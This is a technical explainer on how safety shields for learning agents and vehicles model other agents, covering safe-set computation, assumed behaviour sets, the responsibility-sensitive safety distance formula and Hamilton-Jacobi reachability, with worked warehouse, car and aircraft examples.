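# What a safety shield should assume about other agents

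## What a safety shield does and why other agents complicate it

A safety shield is a program that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks or replaces the action if it could lead to an unsafe state, such as a collision. Computer scientists in machine learning and formal verification call it a shield. Control engineers, who build much the same thing for aircraft and robots, call it a safety filter or safety monitor. The shielded agent is the agent whose actions the shield checks, and the other agents are all the humans and machines in the environment whose actions it does not control.

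To show that an action is safe, a shield has to account for what other agents might do next, so its designer has to assume something about them. A delivery robot may never leave its dock if the designer allows for too many possible behaviours, but it may drive into someone if the safety proof left out what that person does.

Much of the research on shields concerns reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible. The agent has to try actions to find out what they do, and some of them will be harmful. Designers can penalize crashes, but as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a penalty does not guarantee that the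 agent will avoid unsafe actions, even after training.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; presented at the AAAI conference in 2018) brought shields to learning agents. It adapted a 2015 proposal for correcting the outputs of conventional control programs while they run. The method needs a specification of what must never happen and an abstraction, meaning a coarse model of how the environment can evolve. It needs no knowledge of the rewards or of how the agent learns.

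One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. It loses between 0 and 1 litre per second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second. After each switch, the valve must stay in its new setting for three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. A level of 94 litres is acceptable in itself, but three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add six litres and fill the tank. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the basic problem of safety-critical control: an action can look harmless now but lead to a state from which no later action can prevent failure.

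A preemptive shield, or mask, acts before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield acts after the agent proposes an action, and replaces the action if it is unsafe. A time step at which the shield replaces the proposed action is called an override. Masking requires a learning algorithm that can take a list of forbidden actions as input. Replacement works with almost any agent, including one that has finished learning and has no information about the shield, but the designer has to decide what to substitute. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists the usual options: a random safe action, a fixed failsafe manoeuvre, or the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. In the paper's tests on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, every variant kept the system safe, and plain replacement gave the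 best average performance across five learning algorithms. The choice between masking and replacement matters less for the problem of other agents, since both can work from the same set of safe states.

### Computing the safe set

The safe set contains the states from which the shielded agent can stay safe whatever the other agents do within the limits the designer assumes. For a small finite system, a short procedure finds this set by treating the situation as a game in which the shielded agent picks an action, an opponent picks a move, and the two together determine the next state.

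1. Start with all states that are not themselves unsafe.
2. Delete every state in which each action of the shielded agent leaves the opponent some move that leads out of the current set.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing changes.

Let W₀ be the set of states that are not unsafe. Then Wₖ₊₁ contains each state s in Wₖ for which there is an action a such that, for every move b the opponent may make, the next state after (s, a, b) is in Wₖ. The safe set is the Wₖ at which the sequence stops shrinking.

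Suppose a warehouse robot that cannot reverse has to drive through a narrow aisle. A forklift also uses the aisle, but enters and leaves only at the far end. At each step the robot either waits or drives on, and then the forklift driver moves. Six states cover the possibilities. Where the table gives two outcomes, the first occurs if the forklift stays out or backs out, and the second occurs if it enters, remains or drives on.

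| State | Robot waits | Robot drives on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Robot outside, aisle empty | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| 2. Robot outside, forklift in the aisle | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| 3. Robot inside, no forklift | 3 or 4 | 5 or 4 |
| 4. Robot and forklift both inside | 3 or 6 | 3 or 6 |
| 5. Robot through at the far end | 5 | 5 |
| 6. Collision (unsafe) | – | – |

The procedure starts with states 1 to 5. The first round deletes state 4, because the forklift can drive on and cause a collision whether the robot waits or moves. State 3 remains after that round, because state 4 was still in the set when the round began. The second round deletes state 3, because the forklift can enter and produce state 4 whatever the robot does. The third round deletes nothing, because a robot in state 1 or 2 can always wait. The safe set is therefore {1, 2, 5}.

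The shield allows an action only if the system will stay inside the safe set whatever the forklift does next. In states 1 and 2, only waiting passes this test, so the robot stays outside the aisle forever and never reaches state 5, even though state 5 is safe.

Implementations usually work backwards from the unsafe states and collect the dangerous ones, which gives the same answer. Könighofer and colleagues note that this takes time proportional to the size of the graph. The problem is how large the graph becomes. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) explains that the computation needed for a shield grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state, and each additional agent adds its own position and speed.

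### Why other agents are different

In the water tank, the designer can measure the limits of the flow once and build them into the model, because they do not change when the controller improves. Single-agent methods generally make a similar assumption. Krasowski and colleagues, for instance, assume that the transition function is stationary, meaning that the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action, does not change over time.

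A moving object does not by itself break the assumption, because an opponent that follows a known circuit is hardly different from a piece of machinery. Alshiekh and colleagues tested one of their shields in a 15-by-9 grid where an opponent circled the centre. They had a precise model of this environment and computed the shield in 0.6 seconds.

People and learning machines are harder to model, partly because they make choices, and the safety of one agent's action can depend on what another agent chooses at the same moment. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two agents side by side in a corridor of six cells. The agent on the right can safely move left if its neighbour also moves left, but they collide if the neighbour stays put. No list of safe actions for the right-hand agent alone can be correct in both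 cases.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues observe that when several agents learn at once, each faces an environment that is no longer stationary, and the standard proofs that learning settles on a good policy stop applying. Whether a shield stays valid while another agent learns depends largely on how the designer described that agent. A shield that protects against a fixed list of moves stays valid as long as the agent keeps to the list, but one that relies on how often the agent makes each move can go out of date.

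Another difficulty is that other agents react to the shielded agent. A forklift driver who notices that the robot always stops may no longer make way for it, and records from before the robot arrived would not show this.

When one organisation controls every agent, a single shield can check their joint actions, or separate shields can rely on promises about how the other agents will act, as in Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli's *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). On a public road, or in a warehouse with human drivers, the designer usually has to assume how the others will behave. The assumed behaviour set contains the actions, or sequences of actions, by other agents that the shield protects against. Designers choose this set in three main ways.

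The designer can treat each of the other agents as **an adversary** that may do anything physically possible, and have the shield prepare for the worst case. The forklift calculation above made this assumption. Könighofer and colleagues ran a larger calculation, in which a delivery drone shares a grid with a second drone that the shield treats as actively trying to hit it. The shielded drone never violated the safety specification during training and learned its route in a fraction of the time that an unshielded one needed. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result in a small grid world where an adversary tries to catch the agent. Control engineers solve a continuous version of the same problem, with physical positions and speeds instead of numbered states.

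With **a predicted agent**, the designer uses a model of what the other agents are likely to do, often learned from data, and accepts a small risk. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) developed shields for models with probabilities in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. In the form that Könighofer and colleagues describe, an action counts as safe if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps stays below a threshold, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. Suppose the forklift enters the aisle in one step out of a hundred while the robot is inside or driving in. The robot needs two steps to get through, so it would meet the forklift on about 2 percent of trips. If the designer counts every meeting as unsafe, a threshold of 5 percent lets the robot go and a threshold of 1 percent keeps it outside. The threshold applies to each decision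 separately, so risks can add up. In one of the review's examples, an agent may take a 10 percent risk at each of four steps under a 10 percent threshold, for a total risk of about 34 percent.

The designer can instead assume that each of the other agents is a **rule-follower**, which keeps to a shared rule such as a traffic law or a site regulation. Suppose the warehouse forbids forklifts from entering the aisle while a robot is inside. Since the robot moves first, a forklift driver who follows the rule stays out once the robot has driven in. The first round of the procedure still deletes state 4, but state 3 now survives because the forklift may no longer enter there. The safe set grows to {1, 2, 3, 5}, and the shield lets the robot drive through whenever the aisle is empty. Krasowski and colleagues describe a related practice, under the names legal safety and passive safety, in which designers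 do not count an unavoidable accident caused by another agent as the shielded agent's failure.

### Conditional guarantees and overconservatism

A driver on a motorway keeps enough distance to stop if the car in front brakes, and trusts the driver behind to do the same. She can count on not crashing only while the driver behind keeps that distance. A shield's proof is conditional in the same way. It guarantees that the system never reaches an unsafe state as long as the other agents stay within the assumed behaviour set.

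If the driver refused to trust anyone behind her, she could not use the motorway, because nothing she does can rule out a collision from the rear. In Brorholt and colleagues' model of a line of cars, no shield existed for a car with another behind it until they assumed that the car behind would not run into it. Staying off the motorway would be overconservatism, which means blocking actions that would have been safe given what the other agents actually do. The warehouse robot is overconservative too if the forklift drivers in fact always wait.

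Both ideas already appear in the mathematics of Alshiekh and colleagues. In their game, the shield wins in any state where the environment has departed from the abstraction, because the shield only has to work where the abstraction is correct. After such a departure the basic construction no longer restricts the agent, so a designer who wants protection there has to add it separately. They also prove that their shields interfere as little as possible relative to the abstraction. For every action the shield blocks, there is some environment consistent with the abstraction, though not necessarily similar to the real one, in which the action could lead to a violation. The first forklift shield meets this standard even though its robot never delivers anything.

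Adding moves to the assumed behaviour set never makes the safe set larger, because the procedure still deletes every state it deleted before. In the aisle, the two lists of moves differ only in whether the forklift may enter while the robot is inside. The robot waits forever if the shield assumes the forklift may enter. Leaving that move out lets the robot through, but risks a collision if a driver ignores the rule.

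## Writing the assumption down

The belief that "the forklift drivers will look out for the robot" is too vague to compute with. It doesn't specify whether a driver may enter the aisle and then back out, how soon she will notice the robot, or whether two forklifts might arrive together. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, complained that robotics took safety for granted and left it ill-defined. To build a shield, the designer has to replace the belief with a set A, the assumed behaviour set, and then prove that if the other agents stay in A, the system never reaches an unsafe state.

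Much of the theory of such statements comes from synthesis, the branch of computer science that generates programs from specifications. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (Anand, Mallik and colleagues, 2023) defines success under an assumption in terms of strategies, which are rules for picking the next move from everything that has happened so far. Applied to a shield, the definition requires the shield to prevent every unsafe state, whichever strategy in A the other agents use.

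If the specification is a single logical implication, "assumption implies guarantee", software that searches for any program satisfying it can find one that makes the other agents break the assumption, because an implication is true whenever its first half is false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win a match as long as none of his players gets injured, and then injures one himself. In the warehouse, suppose the designer assumes that a forklift always leaves the aisle within a minute. A robot that parks across the exit makes this assumption false, and from then on a collision no longer violates the specification. The implication also requires nothing of the program once the assumption fails for an outside reason. In another of the paper's examples, a flight control system built for fewer than 100 simultaneous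 arrivals could stop serving planes altogether once there are too many.

Anand and colleagues therefore want an assumption to be implementable, sufficient and permissive. An implementable assumption is one the other agents can keep to whatever the shielded agent does. A sufficient one lets the shielded agent succeed from every state where cooperation would make success possible. A permissive one excludes no course of events that meets the specification.

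The site rule that no forklift enters the aisle while the robot is inside is not permissive, because it forbids even harmless behavior, such as a driver entering, seeing the robot and backing out. A permissive alternative is to assume that a driver who meets the robot always backs out. This restricts drivers only when a collision is imminent, but a shield that relies on it will let the robot drive into an occupied aisle, where safety depends on the driver backing out. Anand and colleagues had in mind programs whose designers can pass the assumption on as a requirement, and it is doubtful that permissiveness is an advantage when the assumption is about strangers.

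Neither of the two aisle assumptions contains the other, because one forbids entering and the other forbids driving on. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) gives an example in which no sufficient assumption is the single least restrictive one, so a designer cannot always choose by that criterion.

### What the set has to settle

The core of A is a range of actions at each moment, such as the accelerations and steering angles available to a car. *SPOT*, a tool that predicts where other road users could be, allows for full acceleration, full braking and lane changes within physical limits and traffic rules. The range can differ between agents and situations. When a car merges in front of a faster one, Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts*, give the faster car narrower steering and acceleration limits, because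 it is already in the lane and is less responsible for avoiding a crash. In another example they tie the limits to speed, so a car at its top speed has only a fifth of its normal steering range.

Limits can also change over time to account for reaction time. If a driver needs half a second to notice a hazard, the designer assumes that she may do anything in her range during that half-second and will brake after it. The statement should also include the shielded agent's own delay, since a proof based on an instant response does not apply to a machine that responds late.

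A list of future positions cannot express "she slows down if the robot pulls out". If the designer wants to rely on that reaction, A has to contain ways of responding to the shielded agent as well as fixed sequences of moves.

It also matters who moves first. Suppose a robot and a person approach each other in a corridor wide enough for two, and each picks a side. If the person picks after seeing the robot's choice, and A allows her either side, neither side is safe for the robot. If the robot picks second, it can always take the free side. The actions are the same in both cases, but the safety condition changes from "there is a robot action that is safe for every human action" to "for every human action there is a safe robot action". Cautious designers usually assume the other agent moves second.

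When there are several other agents, the designer has to decide whether to assume they may act as a team. Bahati, Gibson and Bayen (2021), in *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles*, studied an automated car between two human-driven ones. They found some safe states when only the car in front was an adversary, but none when the car behind was one too, even though the automated car could brake and accelerate harder than either. They found safe states again when they replaced the adversary behind with a standard car-following model, in which a driver's acceleration depends on her speed, the gap and the closing speed, and left only her reaction time uncertain. Their paper is a short report of work in progress, and they warn that the model will sometimes fail to capture what people do.

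Other agents also limit each other's movement. A car cannot drive through the one in front of it, so the places it can reach depend on where the car in front can go. *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles* uses this constraint to verify a planned path that looks unsafe if the planner predicts each car separately.

Finally, the statement needs a horizon, the length of time over which the assumption and the promise hold. A plan that is safe for three seconds can end in a state where a crash in the fourth is unavoidable. To prevent this, designers commonly require each plan to end in a state from which the agent can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still where that is allowed.

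### One game with different sets

Once the designer has settled these points, the adversary, the predicted agent and the rule-follower can often go into the same calculation. Leung and colleagues set it up for two cars as a game about distance. The shielded car acts to keep the smallest distance between them as large as possible, and the other car picks actions from A to make it as small as possible:

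value of a state = max over own actions, min over the other car's actions in A, of the smallest distance within the horizon

The distance counts as negative when the cars overlap, so a state with a negative value is unsafe. An adversary's action set A contains every physically possible action, and a rule-follower's A leaves out the actions the rule forbids.

Writing down the assumption for a predicted agent takes an extra step, because a model of behaviour usually gives probabilities, which have to be turned into a set of possible actions. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) keep every action whose probability meets a threshold, drop the others, and treat the remaining actions as equally possible. In one of their examples, the robot's model predicts that a person will walk towards one of two goals,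 but the person walks straight between them. The thresholded set handles this error better than a full probability forecast, and it blocks less space than the set of all places the person could reach.

Leung and colleagues also fit several published safety rules for cars into the game. Some of these rules differ in how the cars choose their actions as well as in which actions the cars may take.

| Safety rule | What the other car may do | When a state counts as unsafe |
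| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-case game | Anything physically possible | The other car can force a crash despite the shielded car's best efforts |
| Forward reachable sets | Anything physically possible | Some pair of paths, one for each car, leads to a crash |
| Safety Force Field | Carry out one of its stopping procedures | Some pair of stopping procedures leads to a crash |
| Responsibility-sensitive safety | Brake at a fixed rate | The cars crash if both brake at their fixed rates |
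| Constant motion | Keep its speed and steering | The cars crash if neither changes anything |

The worst-case game and the forward reachable sets use the same set A, but the forward reachable sets are more cautious because they leave out the shielded car's ability to steer away. Comparing two shields by A alone is fair only if everything else in the game is the same.

Other things being equal, the trade-off from the aisle holds in general. As Anand and colleagues note, a strategy that succeeds under a weaker assumption also succeeds under a stronger one, but the stronger one leaves more behaviour uncovered. One extreme is to assume that all other drivers want to hit the automated car, in which case, according to *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022), it would probably crash every few seconds in dense traffic. The other is to assume that everyone obeys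 the rules perfectly. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, finds that designers use traffic law both to narrow their predictions and to spot drivers who are breaking it.

A system can use a narrow prediction for planning and a wide set for safety checks. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a large language model to propose driving decisions. It plans around the most likely paths of other cars, but checks safety against sets of their possible positions. Its guarantee covers all behaviour consistent with the traffic rules and models it assumes.

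The set A either includes an action or excludes it, and does not record how often agents take it. If A leaves out the forklift's rare entries into the aisle, the calculation treats their risk as zero, whereas the probabilistic shields of Jansen and colleagues account for how likely they are. Althoff and Magdici, in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, object that probabilistic methods can predict how likely a collision is but cannot prove that a manoeuvre is collision-free.

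Excluding unlikely actions turns probabilities into a set, but the small risks still add up. If a driver has an independent 1 percent chance of leaving A at each step, the chance of staying inside it for 100 steps is only 37 percent. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, argue that calling a value the worst case when it is only probably the worst case hides the problem. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) separates probabilistic from worst-case reasoning by combining a probabilistic planner with a check against every position that other cars could reach while obeying the traffic rules.

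### The safe distance between two cars

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) present responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye, and build a theory of duties and blame on it. They start with one car following another in a single lane, a case simple enough to work out by hand. They assume that the car ahead never reverses and never brakes harder than some limit B, but may brake within that limit at any time, for any reason. The follower may speed up during its response time and then brakes to a stop. The safe distance is the gap at which this always ends without a collision.

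Let v be the follower's speed, u the speed of the car ahead, ρ the response time, a the follower's maximum acceleration during that time, and b the follower's braking rate afterwards. A car that brakes steadily at rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops.

1. During the response time the follower travels at most vρ + ½aρ², and its speed rises to v + aρ.
2. It then travels another (v + aρ)²/(2b) while braking.
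3. The car ahead travels at least u²/(2B) before it stops.
4. The starting gap has to make up the difference.

The safe distance is therefore

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B), or zero if this is negative.

The calculation compares only where the cars stop, so it also has to rule out a collision on the way. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, does this by cases, assuming that B is larger than b (the argument also works if they are equal). While the follower is still responding, the car ahead slows down and the follower may speed up. Once both are braking, the car ahead loses speed at least as fast as the follower until the car ahead stops. The gap may widen at first if the follower starts out slower, but once it begins to shrink, it keeps shrinking until the follower stops, so it is smallest either at the start or at the end. If the car ahead brakes more gently, it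 is further forward at every moment, so checking the hardest braking covers everything in A.

A shield can use the formula to decide when to intervene. While the gap is larger than d, the shield lets the agent drive freely, and when the gap falls to d, it makes the agent brake. When there are several cars nearby, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compute the limit on acceleration for each one separately and apply the tightest.

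Two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), one behind the other. The follower has a response time of 0.5 s, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s². At most, it covers 15.25 m while responding, reaches 31 m/s, and needs another 80.08 m to stop, for a total of 95.33 m. The gap it needs depends on how hard the designer assumes the car ahead might brake.

| Hardest braking assumed ahead | Stopping distance of the car ahead | Gap needed | Gap in seconds of driving |
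| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 m/s² | 75.00 m | 20.33 m | 0.7 |
| 8 m/s² | 56.25 m | 39.08 m | 1.3 |
| 10 m/s² | 45.00 m | 50.33 m | 1.7 |
| Stops instantly | 0 m | 95.33 m | 3.2 |

The last row treats every car ahead as if it were already standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this does not allow a normal flow of traffic. Hasuo explicitly excludes such cases, giving the example of a car suddenly stopped by a comet. The formula can also be solved for the braking limit that a given gap assumes. The two-second rule gives a gap of 60 m at this speed, which is enough if the car ahead brakes at no more than about 12.7 m/s². Where to set the limit is partly an empirical question, and Koopman and colleagues doubt that any one figure holds for every car on the road.

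Suppose the designer chose 6 m/s², the follower keeps its 20.33 m gap, and the car ahead brakes at 9 m/s². When the follower begins to brake, the gap has shrunk to 18.96 m and the follower is 5.5 m/s faster than the car ahead. The difference in speed then grows by 3 m/s every second. The cars collide 2.67 s after the car ahead began to brake, with the follower at 18 m/s and the other at 6 m/s, a closing speed of 12 m/s (43 km/h). The proof covered braking only up to 6 m/s². If the follower had also been able to brake at 9 m/s², a gap of 18.64 m would have been enough.

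The formula can also be wrong when the follower has better brakes. If the designer assumes that the car ahead brakes at no more than 5 m/s² while the follower brakes at 6, the formula gives a safe distance of 5.33 m. Koopman and colleagues noticed that the follower can then hit the car ahead before they stop, even though its calculated stopping point is behind that car's. In this example, the cars would touch after about 2.2 s. Koopman and colleagues' correction is based on the moment when both cars have the same speed, here 10 m/s after four seconds, and gives a safe distance of 7.0 m. A designer who wants to keep the simple formula can enter 5 m/s² for the follower as well. This is safe because braking harder than planned only leaves the follower further back, but it raises the required gap to 21.35 m.

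## Treating other agents as adversaries

The safe-distance formula is short because a driver in a single lane has only one dangerous move, braking. If she can also steer, her most dangerous move depends on both cars' positions and speeds. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds this move by solving the game over the distance between the cars, usually against an adversary that may do anything physically possible. It does for continuous positions and speeds what the deletion procedure did for the six states of the warehouse aisle.

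### From distance to override

Let x be the joint state of the two agents, p the shielded agent's action and q the other agent's action. The joint dynamics, ẋ = f(x, p, q), give the rate at which each number in x changes. For two cars in a lane, x contains the gap g, the speed u of the car ahead and the speed v of the follower. If the follower brakes at rate p and the car ahead brakes at rate q, then g changes at the rate u − v, u at −q and v at −p.

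Let l(x) be the signed distance between the agents, which is negative when they overlap. For the two cars, l is the gap. The value function V(x, t) is the same value as before, now written with a starting time t, a horizon T and strategies for the adversary:

V(x, t) = min over the adversary's strategies, max over the shielded agent's actions, of the smallest l between t and T

If V is positive, the shielded agent can avoid a collision until T whatever the adversary does. Nobody can try out every pair of strategies, so the computation relies on a condition that V has to meet at each state and time. This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality, which Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, writes in this form:

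min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

H = max over p, min over q, of ∇V · f(x, p, q)

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| ∂V/∂t | How fast the value changes with the starting time if the state stays the same |
| ∇V | The slopes of V, or how much the value changes per unit of each number in x |
| ∇V · f | The rate at which the agents' movement changes the value |
| H | That rate when the shielded agent picks the best p against the worst q |
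| l − V | How much closer the agents will still come |

The smaller of two terms is zero only when neither is negative and at least one is zero. The term l − V is zero when the agents are already as close as they will get. Otherwise the closest moment is still to come, the first term must be zero, and the value stays constant while both sides play their best.

The two cars are simple enough to check by hand. Suppose the follower can brake at up to b and the car ahead at up to B, where B is at least as large as b. The follower responds instantly, and the horizon is long enough for both cars to stop. The gap is then smallest either now or once both have stopped, so

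V = min{ g, g + u²/(2B) − v²/(2b) }

When the second expression is the smaller, the slopes of V are 1 for the gap, u/B for the speed ahead and −v/b for the follower's speed. Multiplying each slope by its rate of change and adding up gives

∇V · f = (u − v) − (u/B)q + (v/b)p

The driver ahead minimizes this by choosing q = B, and the follower maximizes it by choosing p = b. The terms then cancel, so H is zero. V does not depend on t here, so the first term of the inequality is also zero, as it should be. At 30 m/s, with b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², V is the gap minus 18.75 m. The safe-distance formula gave a minimum gap of 39.08 m with the same brakes because it allowed for a half-second response.

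Most games have no such formula, so software computes V on a grid of states. It starts at the horizon, where V equals l, and works backwards in small time steps. At each grid point, the new value is the smaller of the current distance and the best value the shielded agent can guarantee one step later.

The backward reachable tube contains the states where V is zero or negative, from which the adversary can force a collision within the horizon. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) proves that the exact solution of a closely related equation describes precisely these states. Once the tube stops growing as the horizon gets longer, the states outside it form the safe set.

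The shield looks up V at the current state and lets the agent's own action through while V is positive. When V reaches zero, the shield replaces the agent's action with the action p that achieves the maximum in H, which keeps the value from falling whatever the adversary does. In the two-car example, the agent drives freely until the gap shrinks to 18.75 m, and then the shield brakes at full strength.

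A shield that overrides the agent at the last moment can cause jittery motion as it keeps switching between the agent's commands and extreme ones. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem and works out all the actions that preserve safety at a given state, so that the shield can pick one close to what the agent proposed.

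The rule also assumes that the shield acts at the instant V reaches zero. If the car ahead brakes at full strength and the follower does not brake, ∇V · f equals −v, so V drops by 30 metres every second. If the shield checks ten times a second, V can be just above zero at one check and almost 3 metres below it at the next.

Borquez measured the effect on a simulated robot that drove at 0.3 m/s among four round obstacles, under a controller that deliberately ignored them. The shield checked every 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 seconds. Out of 100 runs at each interval, only 5 to 11 stayed safe. Borquez then enlarged the tube to include every state from which the robot could enter it within one interval, and 67 to 86 runs stayed safe. The paper contains a proof that the enlarged tube prevents all collisions, but the proof relies on an emergency control that adjusts continuously, whereas the robot held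 each command for a whole interval. The median depth of the remaining collisions was at most 16.3 mm, less than the 2 cm grid spacing, so grid errors may also have contributed.

### Who knows whose move

In the definition of V, Mitchell and colleagues let the adversary's strategy respond to everything the shielded agent has done up to and including the present moment, but not to its future actions, which no real opponent would know. If both sides had to fix all their actions in advance, the game would not describe a controller that reacts to what it observes. Letting both sides respond only to the current state would match real controllers best, but this is harder to turn into an equation. Mitchell and colleagues therefore gave the adversary the small advantage of seeing the shielded agent's current action, because this can only add states to the tube and so cannot cause a dangerous state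 to be missed.

For many vehicles the advantage makes no difference. Mitchell (2004), in *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets*, explains that the order of play does not matter if the motion is the sum of a part that depends only on one side's action and a part that depends only on the other's. The braking cars are an example, since the driver ahead does the most damage with q = B whatever the follower does. In other games, according to the CMU Intent Lab, a robotics group, the advantage makes the set of unsafe states slightly more conservative. The effect is much larger in the corridor where a robot and a person each pick a side.

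The same method can handle unknown quantities, such as tyre grip, by letting the adversary choose them. But the adversary can then change the grip from one instant to the next, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that this may be too pessimistic for a quantity that barely varies.

A planner based on forward reachable sets ignores the shielded car's ability to react, and the area it must avoid keeps growing as it plans further ahead. For this reason, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020) chose the backward reachable tube in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*.

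### Tests with aircraft and cars

Mitchell and colleagues applied the method to two aircraft at the same altitude. Each flies at a constant speed, and its pilot controls only how fast it turns. One aircraft, the pursuer, tries to come within a set distance of the other, the evader. Only their relative position and heading matter, so three numbers describe the joint state. For identical aircraft, this game has a known exact solution. Mitchell and colleagues compared their computed tube with that solution at about 240,000 points on the boundary. The average error was below 3 percent of a grid cell, and the maximum was about one cell. The error can go in either direction, so a computed tube may be slightly too small.

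They also report a trial with recorded flights from the Oakland control centre, which handles northern California and Nevada and has to keep aircraft five nautical miles apart. The software ran the game twice for each pair, with each aircraft in turn as the pursuer, and reported a conflict if either one was inside the other's tube. One conflict was between a flight arriving in San Francisco from Philadelphia and another flying from Anchorage to Los Angeles. The air traffic controller had resolved it by sending the first aircraft down to 24,000 feet. In about 1600 examples, the method caught all potential conflicts and raised three false alarms. The trial tested the tube as a warning system that never took control of an aircraft, in open sky and with pilots who were not trying to collide.

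Leung and colleagues handed over control in a full-size test car. The robot car and a virtual car, simulated for safety, started side by side and had to swap lanes in a limited distance, at an average of about 8 m/s. A person steered the virtual car with a joystick, sometimes swerving blindly towards the robot car, which received the virtual car's exact position.

The researchers compared three controllers. The first followed the planned path without allowing for the swerve. The second switched to the strongest avoidance action whenever the value came close to zero, and it tended to brake heavily and swerve well outside the lane. The third followed the plan as closely as it could, but near the tube it allowed only actions that would keep the value from falling even if the other car made the worst possible move. The third controller was almost as smooth as the first and almost as safe as the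 second, measured by how far and for how long the value was negative.

A negative value means that an adversary could force a crash. The value fell below zero for a while under all three controllers, although in theory the second and third should have prevented this. Leung and colleagues think this happened because the mathematical model did not match the real car. The third controller still avoided a collision. A careless driver, unlike an adversary, may not make the moves that would force one.

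In some of the faster trials, the robot car swerved entirely out of its lane, so the team added a virtual wall at the edge of the road and compared in simulation two ways of avoiding it. With a second tube, computed for the robot car and the wall, the car approached the wall until the last moment, then braked almost to a halt and turned the steering to its limit. When the controller accounted for the wall along its whole planned path, the car steered back smoothly.

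The robot car was also overly conservative in these simulations. The other car stayed in its own lane throughout, but the robot car swerved away as soon as it took control, because the tube is wide when two cars drive side by side at similar speeds.

The calculation assumed that both cars had the same limits on power, steering and grip. If the other car were faster, it might be able to catch the robot car from any distance, and the tube could grow without end. The designer could then guarantee safety only over a fixed time horizon.

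### More than one other agent

Leung and colleagues needed seven numbers to describe two cars. Their grid had 13 points for each of the two position coordinates and 9 for each of the other five numbers. This made about 10 million points in total, but neighbouring points were still 2.5 m apart along the road. The computation took about 70 hours on an eight-core processor, after which the car could look up values 100 times a second. The calculation for the wall needed five numbers and about 138,000 points, and took 40 minutes.

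A third car would add four numbers: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. At the same resolution, the grid would grow by a factor of 13 × 13 × 9 × 9, or 13,689, to about 137 billion points. If the running time grew in proportion, the computation would take more than a century instead of 70 hours. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit of grid methods at six dimensions, one fewer than Leung and colleagues used in their coarse grid.

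Computing a tube for each pair and having the shield avoid all of them is a shortcut that can fail even if every pairwise calculation is perfect. Suppose a robot is in a long, narrow aisle with one cart 5 m to its left and another 5 m to its right. The robot can move at up to 2 m/s in either direction, and each cart can move at up to 1 m/s.

- Against the left-hand cart alone, the robot is safe forever, because it can move right faster than the cart can follow.
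- Against the right-hand cart alone, it is safe for the same reason, because it can move left.
- If both carts drive towards it, the 10 m between them closes at 2 m/s, and one of them hits the robot within five seconds.

The robot is outside both pairwise tubes but inside the joint tube. A shield that checks the pairs separately detects no danger until the robot touches a cart. If both carts reach the robot at the same time, the first check requires it to move right and the second requires it to move left. Separate checks can miss a danger, but they never flag a state that is safe under the joint check, because a cart that can force a collision by itself can still do so when a second cart is present.

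Leung and colleagues paired their car separately with the other car and with the wall, so their controller could also face conflicting safety constraints. Their software lets the controller break a constraint at a high penalty, so that it always has a command to send. When constraints conflict, that command may be unsafe.

A designer can still solve the joint game if it is small enough. In the aisle, two gaps describe the whole situation. If the designer requires safety for only three seconds, the robot needs more than 6 m between the carts. For larger systems, Mitchell and colleagues suggest projecting the joint tube onto several spaces with fewer dimensions. The resulting errors enlarge the tube, so they add caution without causing missed collisions.

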